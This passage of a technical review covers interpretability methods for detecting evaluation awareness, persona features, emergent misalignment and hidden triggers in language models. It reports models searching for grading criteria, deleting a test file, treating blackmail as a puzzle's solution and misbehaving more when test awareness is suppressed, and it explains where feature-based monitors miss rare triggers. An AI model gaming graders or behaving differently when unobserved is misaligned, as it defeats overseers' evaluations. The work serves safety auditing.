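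In one scenario, a user asked a credit union's assistant about adding a beneficiary and hinted at suicidal thoughts. The model responded as if to a person in distress, while the verbaliser described a safety test with a grading rubric. Anthropic selected this example and three others because a separate linear probe also scored them highly. The probe was noisy and only weakly correlated with the verbaliser's results overall, so these cases show the strongest agreement between the methods, not the typical level.

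Anthropic used sparse autoencoder features differently in this audit, to select training transcripts for human review. An automated pipeline used contrasting prompts to find features for concepts chosen in advance, including deception and evaluation awareness. Anthropic then recorded each feature's maximum activation on samples of training transcripts and flagged the transcripts where it exceeded the 99th percentile of a calibration set. A language model grouped the flagged transcripts and removed groups where the feature had fired for an uninteresting reason, such as text that merely discussed deception. People then reviewed the most worrying groups.

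By design, each feature flags about 1 percent of transcripts like those in the calibration set. Twenty independent features would together flag about 18 percent. Anthropic doesn't report how many features it monitored or what share of the flags were false, so its examples show that the system can find notable behaviour but not how often it does. In one example, a feature for strategic manipulation fired while the model searched for files containing the grading criteria.

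The features may also have missed Mythos Preview's awareness of a grader in one training task, in which it deleted a test file. The verbaliser's explanations referred to a grader on about 10 percent of tokens, but Anthropic found no feature for this awareness and suspects that its dictionary was too small to contain one. The references to a grader might instead be false, but this is less likely because they recurred over so many tokens, and the task's instructions did mention a reward.

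For its suppression experiment, Anthropic used contrast vectors instead of features. It built them from many matched prompts about test-awareness, sensitivity to monitoring and behaving differently when unobserved. The controls were contrasts unrelated to alignment, such as a train arriving at or leaving a station. These are better matched than random features because they come from the same procedure as the vectors under test. Anthropic also built the vectors from prompts separate from the audit scenarios, so it did not select and test them on the same data.

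Steering away from all three vectors reduced mentions of tests and moderately increased misaligned behaviour. The largest increase was in cooperation with people trying to misuse the model. Power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. The steered model still behaved better than the unsteered Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The experiment used an early version of Mythos Preview, so the effects could differ in the version that partners received.

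### Awareness of graders in later models

Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) covers Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of a single model. Anthropic studied evaluation awareness and reasoning about grading separately and found significant rates of both, which the model did not always put into words. Awareness of a grader became more common during training, varied between groups of coding tasks and was lower in deployment settings. Steering against it changed how Mythos 5 communicated in coding tasks.

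This separation is useful for a feature search because a model can represent that its code will be scored without representing the scenario as possibly fake, and vice versa. Comparing all tests with all real use would mix the two, and the features found would depend on whether most tests were coding benchmarks or invented dilemmas.

In a later card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low". It cited greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.

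### When recognising a test makes behaviour worse

The Claude experiments look for hidden misbehaviour on the assumption that a model behaves better when it recognises a test. Google DeepMind's *Models may behave worse when eval aware* describes cases where the reverse seems to happen. The researchers gave Gemini three kinds of test: 40 office-style tasks that put pressure on its ethics, a number-guessing game in which it could cheat, and a version of the blackmail scenario. A language model read Gemini's full reasoning and judged whether Gemini clearly treated the situation as artificial. In the runs where it did, Gemini behaved unethically almost as often as it did across all runs.

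The average obscured opposite patterns. Gemini misbehaved less than usual when it described the situation as a trap or a safety test, and more than usual when it described it as a puzzle or a simulation without consequences. In some blackmail scenarios, for instance, it reasoned that the convenient details were clues and that blackmail was the puzzle's solution.

This evidence is correlational and comes from written reasoning rather than internal features. Google DeepMind chose the three tests because Gemini's results on them were striking, so the rates don't describe its behaviour in general. The researchers do report similar patterns in other tests. They also derived the categories from an earlier run of the same judge.

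If the pattern is causal, it complicates suppression experiments. Suppose a model interprets half of its tests as traps and misbehaves in 10 percent of them, and interprets the other half as puzzles and misbehaves in 50 percent. If suppressing all awareness moved both rates to 30 percent, the overall rate would stay at 30 percent, and awareness would seem to have no effect. Separate features for traps, puzzles and fiction would reveal the two changes. Some contrast vectors in the Claude audits compare testing with conversation and others compare fiction with reality, which may be one reason their effects on behaviour were so uneven.

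Google DeepMind also argues that if a well-behaved model starts to misbehave during suppression, the result deserves attention, even though steering itself might be the cause. But it considers improvement in a badly behaved model only weak evidence that the model would behave well in real use, particularly when the concern is rare failures.

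## Persona features and features tied to a trigger

To study a persona, researchers can tell a model to act as a lawyer or a ghost, collect as many responses as they need, and label each one with its role. A hidden trigger is an input pattern that switches on a behaviour the model doesn't otherwise show. Triggers are much harder to study because an auditor usually doesn't know what the trigger looks like and may not have a document that contains it. Specificity scores work well for personas, but finding a feature tied to a trigger depends more on which documents and models the search includes than on which score it uses.

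### Persona features in misaligned models

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it malicious in general. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. After OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice about car maintenance, for instance, the model suggested robbing a bank when someone asked how to make money quickly. To find the features behind the effect, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the pretrained version of GPT-4o. Their search had four steps:

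1. Run the original and fine-tuned models on 44 prompts that tend to bring out malicious answers, and average each feature's activation over the tokens.
2. Rank the features by how much their average rose, using nine models fine-tuned on insecure code or obviously wrong advice, and keep the top 1,000.
3. Steer the original model with each of these features at the same strength, and keep the 40 that make it most misaligned.
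4. Adjust the strength for each of the 40 so that no more than 10 percent of responses are incoherent, and keep the ten with the strongest effect.

Like Anthropic's ranking of features by growth over training, the ranking in step 2 doesn't measure how specific a feature is to a persona.

| Feature | Rank by growth on the 44 prompts | Rank by growth on the fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic persona | 10 | 58 |
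| Sarcasm and satire | 31 | 45 |
| Sarcasm in fiction | 55 | 47 |
| Sarcastic advice | 89 | 73 |
| Understatement | 249 | 322 |
| Scathing review | 269 | 316 |
| Conflict in fiction | 274 | below 1,000 |
| "What not to do" | 340 | 795 |
| Miscellaneous fiction | 401 | 573 |
| First-person narrative | 573 | below 1,000 |

The toxic persona feature had the strongest effect on behaviour, but nine other features had grown more. None of those nine made the final list, so steering was needed to find the features that mattered.

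Choosing the 44 prompts required knowing how the model misbehaved. To simulate an audit without that knowledge, Wang and colleagues repeated the ranking on 100 examples from each of the nine fine-tuning datasets. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still in the top 100, but two of the ten features fell out of the top 1,000. An auditor would also have to recognise the important features without a test for the misbehaviour to guide the steering.

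Adding the toxic persona's direction to the original GPT-4o made it answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it from misaligned models suppressed their misalignment. The ten features had different effects. The toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while the feature for sarcasm and satire could cause factual errors.

The toxic persona feature also grew more in every misaligned model than in any aligned one. With so many features, that alone isn't strong evidence. In a comparison of nine misaligned and nine aligned models, an unrelated feature has a 1 in 48,620 chance of showing this pattern, so about 43 of 2.1 million features could show it by luck. The steering results make luck an unlikely explanation for the toxic persona feature.

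The feature might serve as an early warning, because it became more active when only 5 percent of the fine-tuning examples were bad and the model still scored zero for misalignment. However, it wasn't very active in models fine-tuned on human-written data, even though some of those models gave misaligned answers, so low activation doesn't show that a model is safe.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the search on four open models with a more closely matched comparison. They fine-tuned each model on subtly harmful answers and, separately, on good answers about the same subjects, then ranked features by how much they differed between the two versions. A feature that only responds to medical text should grow by a similar amount in both versions and therefore rank low.

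Most of the 200 features with the largest differences were still unrelated to alignment, so the researchers read the features' descriptions and chose about 30 per model to steer. Of the 126 they chose, 25 made an aligned model misaligned. The strongest was a feature in Gemma 3 27B for jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) that ask for an "evil" assistant. Steering with it made 62 percent of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35 percent after fine-tuning.

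As a control, the researchers steered with random features from the same top-200 lists. In the three models with reported averages, each feature's highest misalignment rate averaged at most 0.2 percent for random features and 2.2 to 4.6 percent for the chosen ones. Choosing features by description therefore worked far better than chance, but how much a feature grew didn't predict its effect. The researchers tried extra steering strengths on promising features, which gave those features more chances to reach a high rate, but this probably explains only a small part of the gap.

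A direction found in a misaligned model could be a by-product of the fine-tuning. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) avoids this problem by extracting a set of persona directions before any misaligned fine-tuning. It also compares them with random sets of directions of the same size. This control is necessary because features overlap, so even an unrelated direction can disturb them.

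### Persona vectors and the Assistant Axis

Anthropic's persona vectors start from a trait that researchers name in advance, such as sycophancy. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that an automated procedure needs only a written description of the trait. The procedure generates responses with and without the trait and takes the difference between their average activations, like the contrast vectors in the Claude audits. Researchers can use this vector to steer the model or monitor the trait. Because each trait has one vector, they have no dictionary to search and little need to correct for multiple tests. But the method finds only traits that someone thought to name, whereas Wang and colleagues found the sarcasm features without looking for sarcasm.

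In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used a similar method to compare hundreds of personas in three open models. They prepared five system prompts for each of 275 roles and had the model answer the same 240 questions under each prompt, which gave 1,200 responses per role. They used a language model to filter out responses that didn't express the role.

This design would suit a specificity score well because every role answers the same questions, so differences in the questions can't explain differences between roles. Zero firings in 1,200 independent responses would suggest a true firing rate below 0.25 percent, although responses to the same system prompt aren't fully independent. Lu and colleagues studied directions instead of features, but researchers could run a sparse autoencoder on the same responses and calculate entropy or tau over the 275 roles.

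They averaged the activations for each role and found the direction along which the averages varied most. This direction ran from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to roles such as consultant and reviewer, with the default assistant close to one end. They then defined the Assistant Axis as the default assistant's average activation minus the average for roles the model had fully adopted.

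Steering away from the assistant end made the models more likely to claim another identity, such as that of a human with a birthplace and years of experience. Simulated conversations about emotional problems or the nature of AI drifted in the same direction, while coding and writing conversations stayed near the assistant end. The further a response was from that end, the more likely the model was to comply with a harmful request in the next turn (correlations of 0.39 to 0.52). The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant end, but the demon role led to more harmful responses, so distance doesn't measure harmfulness.

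To limit drift, Lu and colleagues set a minimum value m for the activation h along the axis v:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − m, 0)

This raises the activation along v to m if it is below m, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. In two models, the method cut harmful responses to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60 percent, with little or no loss on four capability benchmarks. The researchers chose the best of many settings using the same jailbreaks, so the reduction may be smaller on new ones.

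### Exclusive to a persona or only stronger in it

Every response has a position along the Assistant Axis, so the axis isn't exclusive to any persona. These positions can be negative, so entropy and tau don't work on them, and shifting the scale to remove the negative values gives arbitrary results. If three personas have positions of −2, 1 and 4, tau is 0.75 after adding 2 to each and 0.28 after adding 12. AUROC is a better choice for directions because it doesn't depend on where zero is.

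Sparse autoencoder features have a natural zero. Wang and colleagues measured the toxic persona feature's highest activation on each of thousands of prompts. This maximum separated jailbreaks that describe a persona without moral limits from ordinary instructions with an AUROC of 0.96, and from other jailbreaks with an AUROC of 0.93. The feature was most active on persona jailbreaks but not exclusive to them, since it was also active on other jailbreaks and slightly active on ordinary instructions.

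An AUROC alone can't distinguish these possibilities, as the invented mean activations below illustrate.

| Feature | Persona jailbreaks | Other jailbreaks | Ordinary instructions | Entropy (maximum 1.58 bits) | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Graded | 10 | 5 | 0.5 | 1.09 | 0.73 |
| Active everywhere | 10 | 7 | 7 | 1.56 | 0.30 |

The exclusive feature separates the two kinds of jailbreak with an AUROC of 0.93 if it fires on 86 percent of persona jailbreaks. The feature that is active everywhere has the same AUROC if its activations are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.45 on each kind of prompt. The two features have very different entropy and tau.

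Even an exclusive feature might not be specific to playing a persona. On web text, the toxic persona feature fires on quotes from morally questionable people, including wartime pilots joking about their attacks. It fires when the model reads about such people as well as when someone asks the model to behave like one. To separate these cases, researchers would need to compare responses in which the model plays a villain with responses in which it discusses the same villain as an assistant.

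The choice of contexts also matters for features tied to tone. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web pages, divided equally among 24 topics, for those that most activated each of 23 features. The top pages for villain features were concentrated in a few topics, but those for features linked to sarcasm or rule-breaking were spread widely. In some cases, no topic had more than 10 percent of a feature's top pages. The feature's entropy across topics would then be at least 3.3 bits out of a possible 4.6, which would make it look unspecific. It could still be highly specific to sarcasm, but measuring specificity by topic would miss this.

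Merging contexts would also change how specific a feature appears. Across the 275 roles, a feature that is equally active in 20 villainous roles and silent in the rest has an entropy of 4.3 bits and a tau of 0.93. If those 20 roles were merged into one villain context, the feature would be exclusive to it.

### Why random samples miss rare triggers

Suppose one document in 100,000 contains a trigger. The probability that a random sample of 10,000 documents doesn't include any of them is

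(1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.90

A feature that responds only to this trigger would then have no activations in the sample, so no score could detect it. A sample needs about 300,000 documents to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one with the trigger.

One example of a feature firing is rarely enough. In a search of 131,072 features, a lone feature must fire on 22 documents to pass the test, and auditors would have to sample about 2.2 million documents to find that many. The test also requires labels, and nobody has labelled the documents by whether they contain an unknown trigger.

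Without labels, the trigger's feature is hard to distinguish from other rare features. If 10,000 harmless features are just as rare, about 950 of them will fire at least once in a sample of 10,000 documents. Setting a minimum activity level can't help, because it would remove the trigger's feature too.

Searching data where the trigger is more common helps much more than changing the score. If the trigger appears in one of every 1,000 documents in a model's fine-tuning data, a random sample of 10,000 documents from that data has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of missing it.

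### Comparing two datasets

If auditors have a suspicious dataset and a similar one they trust, they can label each document by its source instead of by the trigger. Jiang and colleagues compare datasets in four steps:

1. Run both datasets through one "reader" model and its sparse autoencoder. The reader doesn't have to be the model that wrote or learned from the text.
2. Calculate the share of documents in each dataset on which each feature fires.
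3. Subtract one share from the other, and list the features with the largest differences.
4. Use a language model to turn the list into hypotheses about the datasets, then check each hypothesis against the documents.

One study compared Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers to 2,000 programming problems with and without a system prompt announcing an evaluation. With the announcement, structured thinking was 19 percentage points more common, and formal definitions in an academic tone were 18 points more common. The features came from running the answers through Llama 3.3 70B, so they describe how Gemini's answers changed but don't show what happened inside Gemini.

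Subtracting firing rates works for summarizing the main differences between datasets, but like a difference of means, it can easily give a low rank to a feature with a rare trigger. Suppose a feature fires in 100 of 100,000 suspicious documents and none of 100,000 trusted ones. The difference is only 0.1 percentage points, so a feature for bullet points that fires in 60 percent of one dataset and 50 percent of the other ranks far above it. A significance test followed by a ranking by tau would put the rare feature at the top.

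Jiang and colleagues also found an unexpected trigger phrase in the data used to fine-tune Tulu-3, an open model. The discovery came from looking for features of prompts that often occur with particular features of responses. They measured this with normalised pointwise mutual information:

NPMI(i, j) = log[P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j))] / (−log P(i, j))

P(i, j) is the share of examples with both features. NPMI is 0 when two features occur together as often as chance predicts, and 1 when neither occurs without the other. For example, if 2,000 of 10,000 prompts are about maths, 300 responses express hope, and 290 of those responses are to maths prompts, NPMI is 0.445. Jiang and colleagues looked for pairs with a high NPMI but unrelated descriptions, because a link between related features such as "dog" and "pet" is expected.

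In 10,000 training examples, features for maths, lists and mathematical formatting in the prompt were associated with a feature for "hope" in the response. The researchers read the examples and found that responses to maths problems often contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". They then compared subsets of the data to identify five properties of prompts that might produce the phrase. When they gave Tulu-3 new prompts that varied in these properties, it was more likely to use the phrase if the problem had several parts and included a character. This happened even with some programming problems. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has the same base model but different fine-tuning, never used the phrase.

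The case shows how researchers can use a pattern in training data to make a testable prediction about a model. But the phrase was harmless and common enough to stand out in 10,000 examples, so it was much easier to find than a hidden trigger would be. In a test with known answers, the method recovered unusual combinations of features from ten texts mixed with 990 others. Those ten texts made up 1 percent of the collection. A trigger that occurs in one document in 100,000 would be 1,000 times rarer.

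Searching for pairs also increases the risk of chance findings. The dictionary has 65,536 features, so there are about 4.3 billion ways to pair a prompt feature with a response feature. If two features fire only in the same single example, their NPMI is 1. A minimum number of examples and a check on new data are therefore essential.

### Comparing two models with a crosscoder

Auditors can also compare a model before and after fine-tuning. Training a separate sparse autoencoder on each version makes this difficult, because two dictionaries can differ even when the models are the same. A crosscoder learns one dictionary for both. When the two models read text x, each feature j has a single strength fⱼ(x) but two directions, bⱼ for the base model and cⱼ for the fine-tuned chat model. Apart from constants, the reconstructions are:

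base model: Σⱼ fⱼ(x) bⱼ
chat model: Σⱼ fⱼ(x) cⱼ

If only the chat model uses a feature, its base direction should shrink to zero. Researchers therefore compare the lengths of the two directions:

Δ = ½ [1 + (‖c‖ − ‖b‖) / max(‖c‖, ‖b‖)]

When the chat direction is longer, Δ is τ rescaled to (1 + τ)/2, where τ is calculated from the two lengths. A feature usually counts as "chat-only" if Δ is at least 0.9, which is equivalent to a τ of at least 0.8.

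Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, trained a standard crosscoder on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. It had 73,728 features, of which 3,176 passed as chat-only. Most of these weren't specific to the chat model. The false ones came from the penalty that keeps the activations sparse, known as an L1 penalty:

Σⱼ fⱼ(x) (‖bⱼ‖ + ‖cⱼ‖)

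One error, complete shrinkage, occurs when both models use a concept but the base model uses it less. In a simplified version with one concept of strength s, the best length is s minus a fixed amount, with a minimum of zero. If the strength is 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model, and the fixed amount is 0.3, the lengths become 0.7 and 0, and the concept's tau rises from 0.7 to the maximum of 1.

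The other error, latent decoupling, occurs when the crosscoder represents a shared concept with two features, one for each model. Suppose the concept has a strength of 3 and both directions have a length of 1. The penalty is 3 × (1 + 1) = 6 for one shared feature and 3 × (1 + 0) + 3 × (0 + 1) = 6 for two separate features, so it doesn't favor the shared feature. The split makes the concept look both chat-only and base-only.

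### Correcting the comparison with latent scaling

Minder and colleagues developed latent scaling to check whether a supposedly chat-only feature also helps to explain the base model. For either model's activations h(x), they find the multiple of the feature's chat direction c that fits best:

β = Σ f(x) ⟨c, h(x)⟩ / (‖c‖² Σ f(x)²)

The sums run over all sampled tokens. The ratio ν = β(base) / β(chat) is near 0 for a truly chat-specific feature and near 1 for a concept equally present in both models.

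In a simple case where the feature either fires or doesn't, β equals the concept's strength multiplied by the probability that the concept is present when the feature fires. Suppose a feature fires on 100 tokens. The concept has a strength of 2 on all of them in the chat model, but on only 30 of them in the base model. Then β is 2 for the chat model and 0.6 for the base model, so ν is 0.3, even if the length of the base direction is zero.

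The same calculation can identify the cause of a false result. Complete shrinkage leaves the missing concept in the part of the base activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct, while latent decoupling leaves it in the reconstruction, because other features supply it.

Minder and colleagues also trained crosscoders with BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest activations across a batch of text instead of penalising the lengths. A shared concept uses one of those activations as a single feature but two if the crosscoder splits it, so this training discourages splitting. The table shows how many features passed the cut-off for belonging only to the fine-tuned model, and how many of those were false because their ν was above 0.6.

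| Models compared | L1: passed | L1: false | BatchTopK: passed | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, before and after medical training | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, before and after further reasoning training | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | 0 |

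BatchTopK greatly reduced the errors, but the zeros in the last two rows are weaker evidence of this because no features passed the cut-off. Latent scaling still identified 13 features with a ν below 0.2 in the medical comparison. A hidden behaviour is likely to be a similarly narrow change, so researchers looking for one should rank features by ν instead of relying on the length cut-off.

To test whether the features affect behaviour, Minder and colleagues added them to the base model's activations and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They measured how much the next-token predictions differed from the chat model's own. With the BatchTopK crosscoder, the half of the top-ranked features with the highest Δ reduced this difference by 50 percent near the start of responses, while the other half reduced it by 6 percent. With the L1 crosscoder, ranking by Δ didn't identify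 the more influential half, but latent scaling did.

Some chat-only features, which the base model lacks, seem to relate to the chat model's persona. One had a maximum activation of 57.1 when a user asked the model "When were you scared?" and 15.7 for "When are people scared?", so it fires more strongly on questions about the model but not only on them. Many chat-only features may relate to the chat format, since about 40 percent fired mostly on the special tokens that mark the turns of a conversation.

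A crosscoder can't show whether fine-tuning created a concept or only changed when the model uses it. It may also miss rare features. Minder and colleagues confirmed earlier evidence that the model-specific features crosscoders find tend to be frequently active. BatchTopK also favours shared features, because a feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model ranks above one that reduces it by 1.0 in only one model. Choosing the strongest features separately for each model removed this bias and produced more chat-only features, but it also caused more latent decoupling.

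Comparing models doesn't remove the need to sample the trigger. If two models behave identically except when the trigger appears, they will have the same activations on every document without it, and the crosscoder can't learn a feature for the difference from those documents. A sample of 100 million tokens holds 200,000 documents of 500 tokens each, so a trigger that occurs in one document in 100,000 would appear in only about two of them. The fine-tuning data, on which Wang and colleagues ran both models for their second ranking, probably contains many more examples, but auditors need access to it.

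## Checking a flagged feature: missed features, reproducibility and interventions

A feature can have a tau close to 1 on held-out datasets in every prompt format and still misrepresent the model. The score is for one feature in one dictionary, and the dictionary may divide a concept differently from the model. Even a feature that corresponds to something real in the model may have little effect on the model's behaviour.

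### Splitting and absorption

In feature splitting, a larger dictionary divides a broad feature into narrower ones, as with the "San Francisco" feature in Claude 3 Sonnet. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B that has separate features for tokens beginning with a lower-case "l" and an upper-case "L". This split does little harm if researchers notice it, since the two features together cover the concept.

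Absorption is harder to notice. It can happen when a narrow concept always occurs with a broader one, as the word "short" always occurs with "starts with S". Chanin and colleagues found a feature that fired on most tokens beginning with S, but not on "short". A feature for the word "short" fired there instead, and its direction included part of the direction for "starts with S". Switching off the "short" feature weakened the model's preference for the correct first letter far more than switching off any other feature did. This effect was no longer significant when they first removed the "starts with S" part of the feature's direction. They found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested.

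*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, gives a formal result showing that training favours absorption because it makes the features sparser without reducing accuracy. Suppose two concepts have perpendicular directions of length 1, and both are present with strength 1. Two separate features need a total activation of 1 + 1 = 2. One feature that points midway between the two directions reconstructs the same vector with an activation of √2, or about 1.41, so the penalty on activations is lower. In a TopK dictionary, the merged feature uses one of the k places instead of two.

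The same thing could happen to a general "test" feature if the dictionary also has a "maths benchmark" feature. The firing rates below are invented.

| | Maths benchmarks | Other tests | Real chats | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underlying concept | 90% | 90% | 10% | 0.44 |
| General "test" feature | 0% | 90% | 10% | 0.94 |
| "Maths benchmark" feature | 90% | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |

Both features look much more specific than the concept they share. If researchers merge the two kinds of test and both are equally common, the general feature fires in only 45 percent of tests, and someone might conclude that the model often fails to recognise tests.

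Absorption can also make a feature look specific to tests when the model's underlying concept is not. Suppose the model represents "exam question" in 90 percent of tests and in the 30 percent of chats where students ask about homework, which gives a tau of 0.67. If a "homework help" feature absorbs the concept in those chats, the exam feature never fires in chats and its tau rises to 1.

Chanin and colleagues look for splitting by training a classifier on the single best feature, then on the best two, and so on. A large improvement from adding a feature suggests that the concept is split across features. Researchers can then score those features as a group, counting the group as active when any member fires. In the table, this recovers the concept's own firing rates.

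### Sensitivity to similar texts

Tian and colleagues test for missed cases without a description of the feature. They collect 15 texts on which the feature fires, have a language model write ten similar ones, and record how often it fires on the new texts. In a dictionary of about a million features for Gemma 2 2B, most features did well. But of 1,347 that scored highly on interpretability, 82 fired on at most half of the new texts and 23 on at most a fifth.

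Luck may explain some of the 82, since a feature that fires on 80 percent of such texts has a 3 percent chance of firing on five or fewer out of ten, but it can't plausibly explain many of the 23. The new texts were also good imitations. People who judged a sample of the missed texts rated 79 percent of them indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83 percent for texts on which the feature fired.

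Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew, from between 0.92 and 0.94 with 65,000 features to between 0.85 and 0.87 with a million. The study excluded features that fired fewer than 15 times in two million tokens, so these figures may not apply to features that respond to rare triggers.

This test measures sensitivity to texts like the feature's own examples, which is different from sensitivity to the context. A feature for lettered answer options could fire on all ten new texts but miss every free-form test. So researchers also need to measure the feature's firing rate across many kinds of test.

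### Whether another dictionary has the same feature

Dictionaries that differ only in their random starting weights can share as little as 30 percent of their features, as described earlier. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of training data by comparing dictionaries trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with one trained on 500 million. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder weights and its decoder direction both matched it to the same feature in the other dictionary, with a cosine similarity above 0.7 for each match. The table shows the percentage of shared features for Gemma 2 2B.

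| Training tokens | BatchTopK dictionary | Ordinary ReLU dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

The dictionaries trained on less data reconstructed the model's activations almost as well as the one trained on 500 million tokens, so good reconstruction doesn't mean that the features are reproducible. One-to-one matching also pairs every feature, even when no good match exists. In one pair with moderate similarity, the first feature responded to medical terms and the second to mathematical expressions and code. The study only compared dictionaries trained on less data with the 500-million-token one, so it doesn't show how well two dictionaries trained on 500 million tokens each would agree.

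In their 96 GPT-2 dictionaries, Gerasimov and colleagues found that about 52 percent of features reappeared in at least 95 percent of the other runs, while about 10 percent reappeared in at most 5 percent. The unstable features fired less often and tended to respond to surface details such as word fragments, capital letters and punctuation, so a detector for a trigger phrase could easily be one of them.

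A feature that fails to reappear isn't necessarily noise. As a group, the unstable features of one run covered nearly the same directions as those of another, so the dictionaries seem to divide a shared region of activation space in different ways. For such a feature, checking whether the group reappears makes more sense. Stability is also a useful control. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights, few features were stable, even though the features' automatic descriptions could still score well.

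Most of these comparisons match features by direction, but two features can have the same direction and fire on different tokens. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) instead tested matches in vision models by removing a feature, separately removing its match from a second dictionary, and comparing the changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change. Between 12 and 70 percent of matched pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size. No pair passed when the second dictionary had random directions. In the worst setting, 208 of 512 pairs with close encoder and decoder directions still failed.

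Li also found a cheaper check that predicted the result correctly for nearly 99 percent of pairs or more. It compares what the two features add to the activations at their own layer:

error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the cosine similarity of the directions, ρ is the similarity of the firing patterns across tokens, and r is the ratio of the activation sizes. If two features have equal activation sizes, c = 0.95 and ρ = 0.8, the error is 0.48. This is above the cut-off of 0.25, so they fail even though their directions are almost the same. The same formula could be used for language models, but researchers would first need to check that it predicts the effects of ablation in those models.

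Two dictionaries can seem to match worse than they do when one splits a feature that the other keeps whole. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) analyse an idealised case in which several features in one dictionary together reproduce a single feature in another exactly. The similarity between the firing patterns of the single feature and each part is the square root of that part's share of the single feature's activity, so with four equal parts, each similarity is only 0.5. They also found that the match between two dictionaries can depend on the texts used to measure it, so researchers should include texts from the contexts they are comparing.

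However, splitting doesn't explain most of Li's failures. Li tried replacing a feature with a weighted combination of all the features in the second dictionary. Among pairs whose directions were not close, this worked at most 11 times in any setting, out of 544 to 2,048 pairs.

A feature that reappears in a second dictionary can still be a false discovery. If both dictionaries process the same three benchmarks, both may have a feature for a template that those benchmarks share. Comparing dictionaries helps rule out features that arose by chance in training, but checking whether a result depends on the data sampled requires testing on new datasets.

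### Benchmarks with known features

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so researchers can't count how many context-specific ones a search misses, but they can do this with artificial data. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generates activations from 16,384 known features in a 768-dimensional space. Some features tend to occur together, and 10,880 belong to hierarchies in which a narrow feature can fire only when its broader parent does. The benchmark records which true features are present in every sample.

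Chanin and Garriga-Alonso treat each dictionary feature as a detector for the true feature whose direction it matches best. Precision is the share of its firings that are correct, and recall is the share of true occurrences on which it fires. They combine the two in the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The best kind of dictionary had an average F1 of about 0.88. Allowing more active features per sample raised recall and lowered precision. Features in a sparser dictionary may therefore look more context-specific partly because they miss more cases.

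Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use the benchmark to compare designs of sparse autoencoder. They don't use it to test specificity scores, and neither do the studies of languages, personas and test-awareness described earlier. Adapting it would take a few changes:

1. Divide the samples into artificial tests and chats, and group them into documents that share some of their features.
2. Choose 100 true features and make them fire only in tests, at a range of rates.
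3. Train a dictionary without using the labels, then rank its features by tau or another score.
4. Count how many of the top-ranked features match one of the 100, and how many of the 100 have a match near the top.

If 100 features are planted, 80 features pass the cut-off and 60 of those match different planted features, the search has a precision of 75 percent and a recall of 60 percent. Applying the score directly to the planted features would show where the errors come from. If it finds 95 of them, the score and the sample account for five of the 40 missed features and the dictionary for the other 35.

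The recommended dictionary has 4,096 features, so at most a quarter of the true features can have a dictionary feature of their own. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this size because real dictionaries probably have fewer features than the model does. Every concept in the artificial data is also a direction, which may not be true of a real model. A score that does badly on such data is unlikely to work in practice, but a good result doesn't guarantee that it will.

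### Ablating and steering the feature

Researchers test whether a feature affects the model's behaviour by changing only that feature. Ablation subtracts the feature's contribution, fᵢ(x) dᵢ, from the activation, while steering adds a multiple α of its direction, as in the language experiments. Both should start from the model's original activation, because the autoencoder's reconstruction contains errors that can themselves change behaviour.

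An intervention needs controls that are active on the same prompts as the candidate feature. Inactive controls, like the random features in the Sonnet 4.5 audit, make almost any candidate look important. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) avoided this problem by pairing each feature they studied with another from the same layer that fired at the same position and whose contribution was matched in size. The features they studied had weights suggesting that they promote a particular group of words. Ablating the studied feature had a larger effect than ablating its control in 88 to 100 percent of pairs. But they measured the effect on the word that the studied feature was supposed to promote, which gave that feature an advantage. A test-related feature and its controls should be compared on the same outcome, such as how often the model mentions being tested.

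One control isn't enough to judge a single candidate, since even 99 controls can't give a p-value below 1/100. Researchers should also choose which outcome to measure before looking at the results.

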